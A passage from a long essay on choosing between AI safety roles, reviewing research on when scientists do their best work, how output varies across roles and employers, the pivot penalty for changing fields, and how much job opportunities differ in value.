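The early averages are probably too low. The Nobel committees gave their first prizes in 1901, and only to living people. Someone who made a discovery in 1880 at age 60 would have had to live past 80 to win. But *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) found a similar trend among great technological inventors listed in almanacs, so the prize's rules can't explain all of the trend.

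Ages also vary widely around the averages. In Jones's combined data on laureates and inventors, 42% of the achievements came in people's thirties, 30% in their forties and 14% after 50. Among Jones and Weinberg's laureates, differences between fields accounted for about 2% of the variation in age at achievement, and changes over time within fields for about 12%. It is therefore hard to predict from a scientist's field and period when she will do her best work.

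### The burden of knowledge

The average age of discoverers would rise if scientists as a whole got older, even if nobody's abilities changed. Jones separated the two effects by treating the share of discoveries made at each age as

(share of the population at that age × innovative potential at that age) ÷ (the same product added up over all ages)

He took the population's ages from US censuses and estimated how potential varied with age. The typical innovator began making active contributions at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000. The peak in potential moved from around 30 to nearly 40. People did not make up for the late start by becoming more productive in later life. By his estimate, the shift in potential raised the average age of achievement by about five years over the century, and the ageing population raised it by about three.

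Jones's explanation is that each generation has to learn more than the last before it can add anything new, so researchers train for longer and have fewer years left for original work. If people are most inventive when young, they also spend some of their best years studying. Two pieces of evidence support him. Future innovators finished their doctorates at older ages as the century went on, and those whose training was interrupted by the world wars had to make up the lost time afterwards.

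Physics in the 1920s and 1930s is a test in the other direction, because quantum mechanics made some of the older knowledge less useful. The share of physics laureates who had done their prize-winning work by 40 rose to a peak of 78% in 1934, then fell to 19% by 2000. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew little classical electromagnetism, but two years later he developed one of the first complete versions of quantum mechanics.

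Theoretical work was also more common in physics then, and Jones and Weinberg found that theorists did their prize-winning work 4.4 years earlier than experimenters on average. The growth of theory explains only a little of the change. Even if the share of theorists had risen from nothing to its peak of 46%, the average age would have fallen by only two years. The trend towards younger laureates also appeared within each group.

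The link with training is weaker than Jones's account might suggest. Each extra year of age at the highest degree was associated with an achievement only 0.3 years later. At that rate, an eight-year difference in age at degree would correspond to a difference of about 2.4 years in age at achievement, much less than the rises in the table. Age at degree may be a poor measure of how much someone had to learn. But waits for jobs and funding could also delay careers. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) cites evidence that US researchers' average age at their first grant from the National Institutes of Health has risen considerably since the early 1970s. Jones and Weinberg say they have not identified the causes.

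Early peaks also still occur in some fields. *Creative Careers*, a study of Nobel laureates in economics, found that many peaked well before 30. This is hard to reconcile with the usual economic theory, in which people become most productive late in their careers, when they cut back on learning.

### Any paper can be the best one

Nobel laureates are a tiny group, so Sinatra and colleagues looked at when ordinary physicists with long careers wrote their most-cited papers. They found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of papers she published, which they call the random-impact rule. If she writes 50 papers, her first, 25th and last each have a 2% chance of being her most-cited.

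The physicist Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while the chemist John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale forced him to retire. Sinatra and colleagues also found that the papers just before and after a scientist's best paper had no more citations than usual.

Yet most of the physicists published their best paper within 20 years of their first. To see why, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers but kept the publication dates, and the pattern stayed the same. So the best papers tended to come early because the group published most of its papers then, not because early papers were better.

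The physicists' yearly output rose during their careers, and it nearly tripled for those with the most-cited papers. For that group, the running total of papers grew roughly as the square of time. At that rate, a physicist would write a quarter of her papers in the first half of her career, and her best paper would come in the second half three times out of four. The drop after 20 years is probably mostly due to careers ending, or to the data ending before the careers did. Suppose 100 physicists publish at a steady rate for 20 years, and half of them then continue for another 20. Each physicist's best paper will come in the first 20 years for all 50 who stop and for about 25 of the 50 who continue, which is about 75 out of 100.

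The rule is compatible with the rising age of Nobel laureates because it concerns the order of a researcher's papers rather than the researcher's age. Under the rule, people who publish steadily until 65 write their best paper at an average age of 44 if they start at 23, and 48 if they start at 31. Starting eight years later delays the best work by four years on average, close to the five years that Jones attributed to changes in potential.

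Janosov and colleagues found the same random timing in science, film, music and books. But *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the most-cited papers of tenure-line university faculty did not fall at random, although those of other scientists with similar records did. Universities may affect the timing by making a permanent job depend on a few years' work.

The rule applies to citations and may not apply to originality. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) found that researchers' most innovative work came somewhat earlier than chance would predict, but that later peaks tended to be higher.

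### Few careers follow the standard curve

If researchers' best papers mostly come when they publish the most, the timing of peak output matters to a newcomer. In *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016) studied 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada. On average, yearly output rose for about five years after the professors joined the faculty, fell slowly for another five, and then stayed level.

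Only about 20% of individual careers followed the standard curve, in which output rises at first, peaks within ten years and then falls more slowly than it rose. Way and colleagues tested this by fitting two straight lines, joined where the trend changed, to the yearly paper counts of each of the 1,091 professors with 10 to 25 years in the job. Output most often peaked in the fifth year, but some professors published most in their first year and others in their latest.

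For two-thirds of the professors, a straight line fit the data at least as well as a bent one, after a penalty for the bent line's extra complexity. Yearly counts vary a lot by chance, so some of those careers may have followed the standard curve too faintly for the test to detect.

Sunahara and colleagues reduced the noise by smoothing the records of 8,493 leading Brazilian researchers. They found a single peak in 39% of careers and rising output in another 35%. Peaks came much more often in mid-career than early on. Among researchers with more than 24 years' experience, 65% had a single peak, compared with 27% of those with 10 to 14 years. Many of the rising careers had probably not peaked yet. These researchers all held a competitive fellowship, so people whose output collapsed early would be missing.

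Paper counts also become a worse measure of a person's own work as she becomes more senior, because some of her later output is her students' work. In Way and colleagues' data, 70% of professors were first author on a smaller share of their papers in their second three years than in their first three. However, Sinatra and colleagues found the same random timing when they left out papers with several authors, so students' work doesn't explain the random-impact rule.

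### Hot streaks

A researcher's best paper can come at any time, but the second-best is more likely than chance to come close to it. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* studied 20,040 scientists, along with artists and film directors. The scientists' two most-cited papers were back to back 1.57 times as often as they would be if each scientist's papers were put in random order. This is still uncommon, since in a career of 50 papers the top two would be back to back about 6% of the time, compared with 4% by chance.

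Liu, Wang and colleagues explained the clustering with a model in which the average quality of a person's work jumps to a higher level for a while and then falls back. By their estimate, 90% of scientists had at least one such streak, and about two-thirds of those had only one. A typical streak lasted 3.7 years, about a fifth of the career. Scientists published no more papers than usual during a streak, but those papers got more citations.

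The streaks began at random points. That is why a single best paper also seems to come at random, even though good papers cluster.

The 90% figure may overstate how common streaks are, because a search for the best stretch in a noisy record will usually find one, and a cluster of well-cited papers may show only that a topic was fashionable. But hits occur next to each other more often in real careers than in shuffled ones, which is good evidence that some streaks are real. This makes a newcomer's short record harder to interpret, since three years of excellent papers could be her usual standard or the only streak she will have.

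### Do young scientists have more original ideas?

Recent research has moved from counting citations to studying the kind of contribution people make at different ages. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022) found that the works scientists cite become about a month older with each year of their careers. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a larger study by the same group, published in *Science* in 2026, which covered 12.5 million scientists and found that as scientists aged, their papers became more novel but less disruptive.

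A novel paper, in this sense, combines ideas that nobody had connected before, while a disruptive one replaces older ideas. Researchers usually measure disruption with this index:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

For a given paper, nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only its references. If all of these later papers cite the paper but none of its references, D is 1.

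Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the index measures citing habits. A paper that only three others cite can score 0.33 if two of them ignore its references, even if it isn't a breakthrough. Using the *Science* study's data, they found that Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the highest shares of papers scoring above zero. China's share was 26.9%, although the average career age of its scientists was nearly the same. Age therefore doesn't explain these differences, and a greater ability to overturn theories probably doesn't either.

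*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) repeated the analysis of ageing with several other measures. Scores on some of them still fell with career age, but the study concluded that earlier results about disruption may mostly reflect something other than the ability to produce foundational work. So although other researchers seem to cite a scientist's papers differently as she gets older, it is much less clear that her ideas become less important.

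A fall in disruption could also reflect the rise in novelty. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) found that, across 41 million papers, more novel papers tended to be less disruptive. A researcher who moves from replacing ideas to combining them will score lower on D even if her work is just as useful.

The decline also differs between people. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years and grouped them by how widely they explored different fields. Disruption fell with career age in every group, but generalists late in their careers were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper as specialists early in theirs. Early success may instead be a disadvantage. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) found that people whose hot streak came in the first fifth of their careers did less disruptive work than those whose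 streak came later, and Cui and colleagues found that the references cited by people who succeeded early aged faster.

### Starting late

Most of these studies measure career stage by years since a person's first paper, so a 45-year-old who has just left industry counts as being at the start of her career. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) found that teams with a larger share of beginners, defined as first-time authors regardless of age, wrote more disruptive papers. Cui and colleagues also found that scientists who changed topics, moved to new institutions or worked with younger co-authors cited more recent work than their peers. People who make such changes may already have been more open to new ideas.

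A late start leaves less time for research. Suppose two equally able researchers each write two papers a year until they are 65, one starting at 25 and the other at 40. The first writes 80 papers and the second 50, so the late starter has a 38% chance of writing the best of the 130. Over any ten years when both are working, they produce the same amount. If the next decade matters most, the late starter loses little beyond the time she needs to learn the field.

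Pierre Azoulay and others reported in 2020 that the founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of new US firms were 45 on average when they started them. Founders often already know their industry well, so this is evidence that experience can be worth more than youth. It doesn't show that newcomers to a field do best in middle age.

### Joining a young field

If Jones is right, a young field should be easier to enter because there is less to learn. Technical AI safety is young, and computer science, the closest established field, moves quickly. Cui and colleagues found that computer scientists cite works that are about seven years old on average, compared with thirteen for mathematicians. But quantum mechanics is only one example of a young field, and its young stars had studied mathematics and physics for years.

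Older researchers can benefit too. Jones and Weinberg found that physicists who were already working began citing more recent papers as quantum mechanics developed. A short training period mainly reduces the head start of people who have been in the field for ten years. It helps everyone who enters, so it doesn't improve a newcomer's personal fit compared with other newcomers.

### How soon can someone judge her fit?

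The lack of an early hit is very weak evidence of poor fit. Under the random-impact rule, someone who will write 50 papers has only a 10% chance of writing her best one among the first five. The typical quality of those five papers is better evidence of her fit, though it still leaves a lot of doubt.

She should also compare herself with people at the same career stage. Suppose new researchers write two papers a year on average and those with five years' experience write four. A newcomer who writes three has a fit of 0.75 compared with the experienced researchers, but 1.5 compared with other newcomers.

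The woman with two offers could easily make this mistake when she predicts that she would be about average at research. If she had experienced researchers in mind, her long-run fit might be 1.3 instead of 1. With a fit of 2 in operations, her break-even ratio would then fall from 2 to about 1.5, so research would need much less of an advantage in importance to be the better choice.

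## Does someone who excels in one role excel in others?

Personal fit helps someone choose between jobs only if it differs between them. Suppose someone would produce 1.5 times the average in operations and half the average in research, engineering and policy. Other people might do better in all four roles, but operations is still his best choice unless another role is more than three times as important as operations.

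Nearly all the figures for scientists and programmers compare different people doing the same kind of work. Someone choosing a role needs to know how much their own output would vary between kinds of work.

### General and role-specific ability

A simple model splits the logarithm of a person's output in a role into two parts:

ln(output) = g + s

Output here is a multiple of the role's median. A person's general factor, g, is the same in every role and might include intelligence, energy and reliability. The specific factor, s, differs from role to role and might include a talent for mathematics or for calming angry colleagues. ρ is the correlation between people's ln(output) in any two roles. If ln(output) has a standard deviation of σ in every role, g has a variance of ρσ² and s has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². The same people lead in every role if ρ is 1, while someone's standing in one role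 doesn't help predict their standing in another if ρ is 0.

If we draw four numbers at random from a bell curve, the largest is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean of the four. So if a person could take any of four roles, her output in the best one typically exceeds her own average by a factor of

exp(1.03 × σ × √(1 − ρ))

Her own average here is the average of the logarithms.

| ρ | Best role ÷ own average (σ = 1) | Best role ÷ second-best role (σ = 1) | Best role ÷ own average (σ = 0.5) |
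|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

With σ at 1, someone at the 99th percentile of a role produces about ten times as much as the median person, whatever ρ is. So people can differ tenfold in a role even though the typical person gains only 60% by picking her best role. She gains even less if she would otherwise have picked her second-best.

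A σ of 1 is also on the high side. Jørgensen estimated 0.36 and 0.47 for lasting differences between programmers, so the last column is more accurate for that kind of work. The table also assumes that she knows which role is her best. If her guesses about s have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, the exponent halves. With σ and ρ both at 0.5, following her best guess would then typically bring her only about 20% more than her own average.

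A test or interview that measures only general cognitive ability (g) can accurately predict that a candidate would be good at both jobs, but it can't show which one suits her better.

We can also use the model to check the beliefs of the woman with two offers, who expects to be excellent at operations and average at research. Suppose we knew only that she would be at the 90th percentile in operations. Our best guess for research would then be the 74th percentile if ρ is 0.5, and the 85th if ρ is 0.8. The chance of her being no better than the median researcher would be 23% in the first case and 4% in the second. Unless she has tried research or has other evidence of how good she would be at it, she is probably underrating herself.

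### When one role has a heavier tail

General ability can still affect the choice if output is more unequal in one role than in another. Suppose σ is 1 in research and 0.4 in operations, and someone would be at the 98th percentile in both. She would produce 4.7 times the mean in research but only 2.1 times in operations, so her fit is more than twice as high in research.

By contrast, someone who would be at the median in both roles would produce 61% of the mean output in research and 92% in operations, so her fit is 1.5 times as high in operations. With these spreads, the roles suit a person equally well if she would be at about the 76th percentile in each.

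By this reasoning, people with a lot of general ability should lean towards heavy-tailed roles and most others should lean away from them. How far depends on how unequal research output is. If we use the long-career physicists' σ of 0.57 for papers instead of 1, the person at the 98th percentile has a fit for research only 1.3 times their fit for operations. We should also exclude any part of the spread that comes from luck.

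### What different jobs have in common

Daniel and Todd conclude that general mental ability predicts performance in typical jobs, but that it is unclear how strongly. Even the higher estimates would not make ρ very large. Suppose mental ability correlates at 0.5 with performance in each of two jobs, and the jobs have nothing else in common. Performance in one job then correlates at only 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) with performance in the other. If mental ability correlates at 0.3 with performance in each job, the correlation between the two jobs is 0.09. For ρ to reach 0.5, other qualities, such as diligence or good judgement, must carry over too.

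The value of ρ also depends on who is applying. People who have got through selective universities and employers probably differ less in general ability than the public does, so specific strengths account for more of the differences between them. If ρ is 0.5 in the whole population and selection halves the variance of g, ρ falls to about 0.33 among the people selected. If AI safety organisations recruit mainly from such a group, choosing the right role matters more for their applicants than for people in general.

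### The same job with a different employer

A star's performance can drop even when they move to a similar job at another employer. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Analysts counted as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine's poll of money managers ranked them among the best covering their industry in any of those years. Those who changed banks usually kept covering the same industry for the same clients, but their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

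Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that analysts' performance fell most when they moved to weaker firms or moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally strong firms did worse for only two years, and those who moved to stronger firms or brought colleagues with them had no significant decline.

Most of the lasting drop in performance after a move seems to come from losing good support. One analyst told Groysberg and colleagues that he had spent three days getting information that his assistant at Merrill Lynch could have found in under an hour. Groysberg's team later reported in *What It Takes to Make ‘Star’ Hires Pay Off*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, that analysts performed better the more high-quality colleagues they had. But support doesn't seem to explain everything, because analysts who moved to stronger banks did not improve. Some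 of them may have had little room to improve because they were already ranked at or near the top.

Two things could make the fall look larger than it was. Clients decide the rankings, and a bank's good salespeople get clients to notice its analysts, so some of the fall was in recognition rather than in the quality of the analysts' work. The analysts may also have tended to leave just after their best years. Comparing them with analysts who stayed does not fully solve this problem, because analysts whose work is about to get worse may be more likely to leave.

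Surgeons offer a cleaner comparison because some operate at several hospitals during the same months. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, analysed more than 38,000 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals. They measured performance by how many patients died in hospital, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. They aimed to separate the effects of the surgeon, the hospital, and the particular pairing of the two.

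Surgeons who had operated more at a hospital in the previous quarter had a lower patient death rate there. An increase of one standard deviation in those operations was associated with a fall in the death rate of 0.34 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the predicted average of 1.8%. A similar increase in operations at other hospitals was associated with a fall of only 0.01 points, which could easily be chance. Practice seems to help mainly in the hospital where a surgeon gets it. The surgeon may learn to work with particular nurses and anaesthetists, or the hospital may give its busiest surgeons its best staff.

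The effect on a surgeon's overall record is modest, though. Huckman and Pisano estimate that a typical surgeon who splits her operations 60–40 between two hospitals could lower her patients' death rate by about 11% by moving all her operations to one. That would move her from the 50th percentile to the 43rd, where lower is better.

They also found that the past death rate of a surgeon's patients across all hospitals predicted her later results, while the hospital's past rate did not. This shows that surgeons' results persist, but it is weaker evidence that they carry over to a new hospital, because a surgeon's past rate includes operations at the same hospital. For surgeons who worked at only one hospital, it includes no other operations.

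### From selling to managing

When a salesperson becomes a manager, the work changes. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, studied such promotions at 131 firms. The Peter Principle is the idea that organisations keep promoting people who are good at their jobs until they reach a job they are bad at. Records on almost 40,000 sales workers let the researchers compare each person's sales before promotion with their team's results afterwards.

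*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Naked Capitalism, 2019) reports that a worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month. But among workers who became managers, those who had sold twice as much contributed 7.5% less as managers.

This pattern can arise from how firms choose whom to promote, even if being good at sales doesn't make someone worse at management. Suppose the two skills are unrelated, so half of the good sellers and half of the poor sellers would make good managers. A firm promotes everyone except the people who would be bad at both. The poor sellers it promotes are all good managers, because it passed over the rest, but only half of the good sellers are. Sales and management skill are therefore negatively related among the new managers, even though they are unrelated in the workforce.

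The same thing can happen in an AI safety organisation that hires people who are either brilliant researchers or very good organisers. Staff might conclude from their colleagues that the two talents rarely go together, even though the hiring policy created most of the pattern.

The study is better evidence about how to predict success in a new role. Benson and colleagues found that firms gave too little weight to information that predicted good management better than sales did. According to Quartz's *Your hotshot coworker would be a terrible boss, and research proves it*, one useful sign was a record of making sales jointly with colleagues. Teams sold 30% more under managers who had made twice as many joint sales, although these managers had rarely been top sellers. Selection may have distorted this figure too, but it makes sense that teamwork is a better guide to management than individual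 sales.

A researcher considering a management or operations job can probably judge her fit better by how well she has run shared projects or trained new colleagues than by how many papers she has published.

Firms may have good reasons for promoting top sellers anyway, since the prospect of promotion encourages everyone to sell more. Benson and colleagues found that when choosing managers, firms gave sales less weight if the job carried more responsibility, which is consistent with firms knowing that the skills differ.

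### The pivot penalty

Scientists who change topics keep the same kind of job but can use less of what they know. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied how such moves turn out, using 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2015. They measured the size of each move by comparing the journals that a paper cites with those that its author had cited over the previous three years:

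pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a lists how many times the new paper cites each journal, and b lists the same counts for the author's earlier papers. The product a · b multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cite journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and her new paper cites B 15 times and journal C 20 times. Her pivot size is 1 − (40 × 15) / (50 × 25), or 0.52. It would be 0 if her new paper cited the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cited only journals she hadn't cited before.

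Fairly large pivots are normal. The median was 0.60 for papers published in 2020 on subjects other than COVID-19.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was in the most-cited 5% for its field and year. An earlier version of their paper, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), gives these results:

| Comparison | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
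| All papers | 7.4% are hits | 2.2% are hits | 5.2 points |
| Each researcher's papers against her own other work | 2.1 points more hits | 1.8 points fewer hits | 3.9 points |

The first row partly reflects who makes large moves, since less successful researchers may change topics more often. The second row removes that problem by comparing each researcher with herself, and three-quarters of the gap remains. In a separate analysis of papers from 2005 to 2010 by authors who had published repeatedly in the same journal, Hill and colleagues found that the penalty within a researcher's own work was only 55% of the raw penalty.

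Other measures also fell with larger pivots. Papers with the smallest pivots had about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest had about 55% fewer. Nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest. Among US patents, the share that were hits fell from 8.0% for the smallest pivots to 3.8% for the largest. The penalty appeared in 93.5% of the 153 scientific fields tested, and it has grown over the past five decades.

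Hill and colleagues found no sign that large pivots make up for frequent failures with occasional extraordinary successes. Papers with large pivots were even rarer among the most-cited 0.1% than among the most-cited 10%.

They estimate that entering a new field lowers the chance of a hit by about 40%. They got this figure by applying the raw relationship between pivot size and hits to the average rise in pivot size when people switch fields, from about 0.5 to 0.7. If only 55% of that relationship is due to the move itself, the drop is about 22%. For a researcher deciding whether to leave her old field, the break-even ratio would then be about 1.3 instead of 1.7, assuming useful output falls in proportion to hits.

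COVID-19 gave scientists an unusually strong reason to change topics. The median pivot size for papers on the disease in 2020 was 0.82. These papers generally appeared in more prestigious journals than other papers, but the penalty for large pivots offset most of that advantage. Hill and colleagues found that the 45% of COVID papers with the largest pivots appeared, on average, in less prestigious journals than non-COVID papers with a median or smaller pivot.

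The pattern was less consistent for COVID research. Larger pivots were associated with less prestigious journals in only 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% for other work published that year. Many fields had few COVID papers, so some of the exceptions are probably noise. But large pivots may well be less of a disadvantage on a subject that nobody had studied before.

### Why do large moves do worse?

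Comparing a researcher with herself controls for lasting differences in ability, but not for differences between her projects. Hill and colleagues attributed each paper to all its authors, so if a statistician spends a week helping a medical team, the resulting paper counts as a large pivot for her, even though she never tried to become a medical researcher. People may also change topics because their old work has stopped producing results, in which case staying would have gone badly too.

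To study moves that researchers had not simply chosen, Hill and colleagues looked at scientists who had cited, but not written, a paper that a journal later retracted. Those who had cited it more than once made larger pivots after the retraction than similar scientists did, by 0.037 on average, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

If the larger pivots caused all of that fall, the penalty would be more than four times as steep as the one within researchers' own work, which is hard to believe. A retraction can also spoil work in progress and put readers off the whole subject, so changing topics probably didn't cause all of the fall. The retractions support the idea that forced moves carry a penalty, but they are a poor guide to how large the penalty would be for a chosen move.

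Reputation could also explain part of the penalty, since readers may overlook good work by someone they have never heard of. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher in the same journal, the penalty was 26% smaller than across all her work. This suggests that reputation matters, though papers in the same journal can still attract different readers. Large pivots also did worse with people who have less reason to care about academic standing. Hill and colleagues found that inventors were 43% less likely to cite papers with the largest pivots than those with the smallest, and that the stock market valued patents with the largest pivots 29% lower.

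If reputation were the main cause, young researchers should face a smaller penalty, because they have less reputation to leave behind. When each researcher's papers were compared with one another, the penalty was larger for those one to three years into their careers than for those with ten years or more, although the difference could be due to chance. These young researchers had all published five papers in the previous three years, so they were not typical beginners.

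A reviewer for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, raised other possible explanations for the penalty in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), including the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and the decision to measure pivots by journal instead of by field. Hill and colleagues found similar penalties when they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so a slow reception is unlikely to explain much. The penalty also remained when they measured pivots by field.

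Using journals to measure pivots is a more serious problem in computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences. The database treats each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so someone who cites the latest work on her usual topic can appear to have changed direction. Three small areas of computing were among the ten fields with no penalty. The larger areas showed one, but pivot size is probably a poorer measure of real change in machine learning than in chemistry.

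### Does the penalty fade?

The figures describe individual papers, so they don't show what happens to someone who moves to a new field and stays there. Suppose a physicist starts working on AI safety in 2026 and publishes only on that from then on. By 2030, all her papers from the previous three years will be about AI safety, so her next one will count as a small pivot. That classification doesn't tell us whether the paper will be as good as her physics would have been. Hill and colleagues leave longer-run shifts to future work, including the question of whether someone whose first attempt fails should give up or keep going.

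Studies of specialisation give some indirect evidence. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares researchers with themselves at different times. When they were one standard deviation more specialised, their papers received about 26% more citations. The benefit was smaller for experienced researchers, but specialisation never became a disadvantage.

The relationship between changing topics and productivity also seems to depend on career stage. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng et al., 2019) found that the most productive scientists switched less than others during their first twelve years and more than others later. A beginner might switch often because nothing is working, so the early pattern doesn't prove that switching made anyone less productive. Still, it gives newcomers some reason to stay with a topic long enough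 to become good at it.

The analysts who moved between equally strong banks are the best evidence here that a loss from changing jobs can be temporary. Someone who produces 20% less for two years and then recovers fully loses only 2% of her output over a twenty-year career, which is too small a loss to justify staying in a badly suited job. But the analysts kept their specialism when they changed banks, so a scientist who moves to a new field could take much longer to recover.

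### Which moves resemble a change of role in AI safety?

Most of these studies are about keeping the same role in a new place or on a new subject.

| Move in the studies | What changed | Closest equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts changed banks | Employer and support | A researcher joins another safety organisation |
| Surgeons operated at several hospitals | Staff and surroundings | An engineer divides her week between two teams |
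| Scientists changed topics | Specialist knowledge | A physicist starts doing alignment research |
| Salespeople became managers | The tasks themselves | A researcher becomes a research manager or chief of staff |

Only the salespeople changed roles in the sense that matters to the woman with two offers, and they stayed in the same firm and industry. None of the studies followed people from research into policy or compared the same people in research and operations. Any value of ρ for AI safety roles is therefore a guess, though ρ is probably higher between experimental research and software engineering, which share many tasks, than between research and operations.

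The pivot penalty also has a limited effect on personal fit, because fit compares someone with the other people likely to take the job. If most people who enter alignment research come from other fields and lose 20% of their output at first, a researcher who loses 20% too can still have a fit of 1. The loss makes the role less valuable for a while, but it lowers her fit only if her competitors are already specialists.

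If the woman with two offers has run operations for five years and never done research, part of her advantage in operations comes from practice, and she could get practice in research too. If both jobs would be new to her, only differences in how quickly and how well she would learn them should affect the choice.

The model can at least show how unusual her position would be. Her fit of 2 in operations and 1 in research means she would do twice as well in operations as in research, relative to other people. With σ at 0.5 in both jobs and ρ at 0.5, about one person in six would have a gap at least that large in favor of either job. If ρ were 0.8, about one in 35 would. With σ at 1 and ρ at 0.5, about half of all people would.

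## How much more valuable are some AI safety roles than others?

The woman with two offers thinks research is more important than operations, but she hasn't said by how much. Her fit of 2 in operations would make up for a small gap in importance, but not for a tenfold one.

### Are opportunities to do good heavy-tailed?

In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) examine an assumption behind effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. They call it the Heavy Tail Hypothesis. It holds that the best causes, projects and charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for a large part of all the good that altruists do. If the same is true of jobs, choosing the right one could matter far more than being good at it.

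The best-known evidence comes from global health. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's 2013 comparison of about 100 health programmes in poor countries. Per dollar, the best 2.5% prevented about 50 times as much illness as the median programme and 11 times as much as the mean. 80,000 Hours then collected similar data on education, climate and social policy. In the larger data sets, the top 2.5% were roughly 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean.

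One of Kokotajlo and Oprea's arguments for the hypothesis resembles Shockley's hurdles. They say a charity's effectiveness is the product of many separate factors, so it should vary at least as much as a log-normal distribution. But they argue that harm should also have a heavy tail, for similar reasons. There is some support for this in data on about 370 US social programmes, of which about 19% left people worse off and a few did most of the damage. A type of work can therefore do harm on average even if almost every example of it does good. For example, if 99 projects are each worth 1 and the hundredth is worth −200, the total is −101.

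AI safety may have harmful extremes too. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter said that the top AI companies had grown out of AI safety. Another replied that those companies' staff might otherwise be at Google or Meta, with much less of a safety culture. If a role does harm on average, someone who excels at it may do more harm than someone mediocre.

### From charities to jobs

The figures for charities probably exaggerate how much jobs differ, partly because they measure good done per dollar. Some programmes cost far more than others, and in the data sets that 80,000 Hours checked, dividing results by cost widened the gaps between them. Much of this variation in cost doesn't affect someone choosing between two jobs, because she would spend the same number of working years on either.

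The differences also tend to be smaller within a narrower field. Among the US social programmes that did some good, the top 2.5% returned 16 times the mean. The equivalent figure was 6 times the mean for those in school education and about 3 times for those in criminal justice.

If value follows a log-normal curve, these figures imply that the better of two randomly chosen criminal justice programmes is typically worth about twice as much as the other. In education it is worth two to five times as much, depending on whether we fit the curve to the top 2.5% or to the mean and median. Jobs in AI safety may vary more than school programmes. It would be unsurprising if one serious offer were two or three times as valuable as another, but we would need a specific reason to believe it was ten times as valuable.

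Errors in the estimates also make the gaps look larger than they are, because options that seem outstanding are often overestimated. If half of the variation in the logarithms of a set of estimates is error, an option that looks ten times as valuable as the typical one is probably only about three times (√10) as valuable.

80,000 Hours estimates that the best measurable solutions to a problem are 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean. It expects that ratio to be another 2 to 10 times higher if we include work whose effects nobody can measure in advance, such as most AI safety work. But someone choosing a job can act only on the differences she can predict.

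### Could fit outweigh importance?

In a 2026 personal draft, Brewer sets out the view that people should first narrow their options to causes that look good by impartial standards, then choose mainly by fit. On this view, "mere 1-10x differences in abstract importance" matter less than how well someone does the work. Doing it exceptionally well may also require caring about it, which is hard to force.

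Differences in fit can outweigh differences in value between roles at the lower end of that range, but rarely at the upper end. The top 10% of long-career physicists average 2.8 times the median by number of papers and 4.9 times by citations. A tenfold gap appears only between the top 1% and the median by citations, and part of that gap is luck. Lasting differences in speed among programmers are smaller.

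One reply Brewer gives to this view is that people often care less about a job's exact subject than about features many jobs offer, such as close teamwork or quick feedback. Another is that it would be suspicious if the work someone most enjoys also did the most good. She ends up unsure which view is right.

A 2024 EA Forum essay, *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, makes the more basic objection that nearly every result depends on many people, so it makes little sense to say that one of them had a thousand times the impact of another. The essay accepts that some work is useless or harmful, but doubts that the useful options differ by orders of magnitude. It also warns that belief in huge differences can make people arrogant and dismissive of nurses, teachers and civil servants. The author later softened some of the conclusions.

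Jobs can be compared even when people share credit for a project. If a project worth 100 needs both a researcher and an operations manager, it would lose all 100 if either one were missing. Adding up their contributions would therefore give 200, twice what the project is worth. But someone choosing a job only needs to compare what would happen if she took it with what would happen if she didn't.

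### Importance changes as people move in

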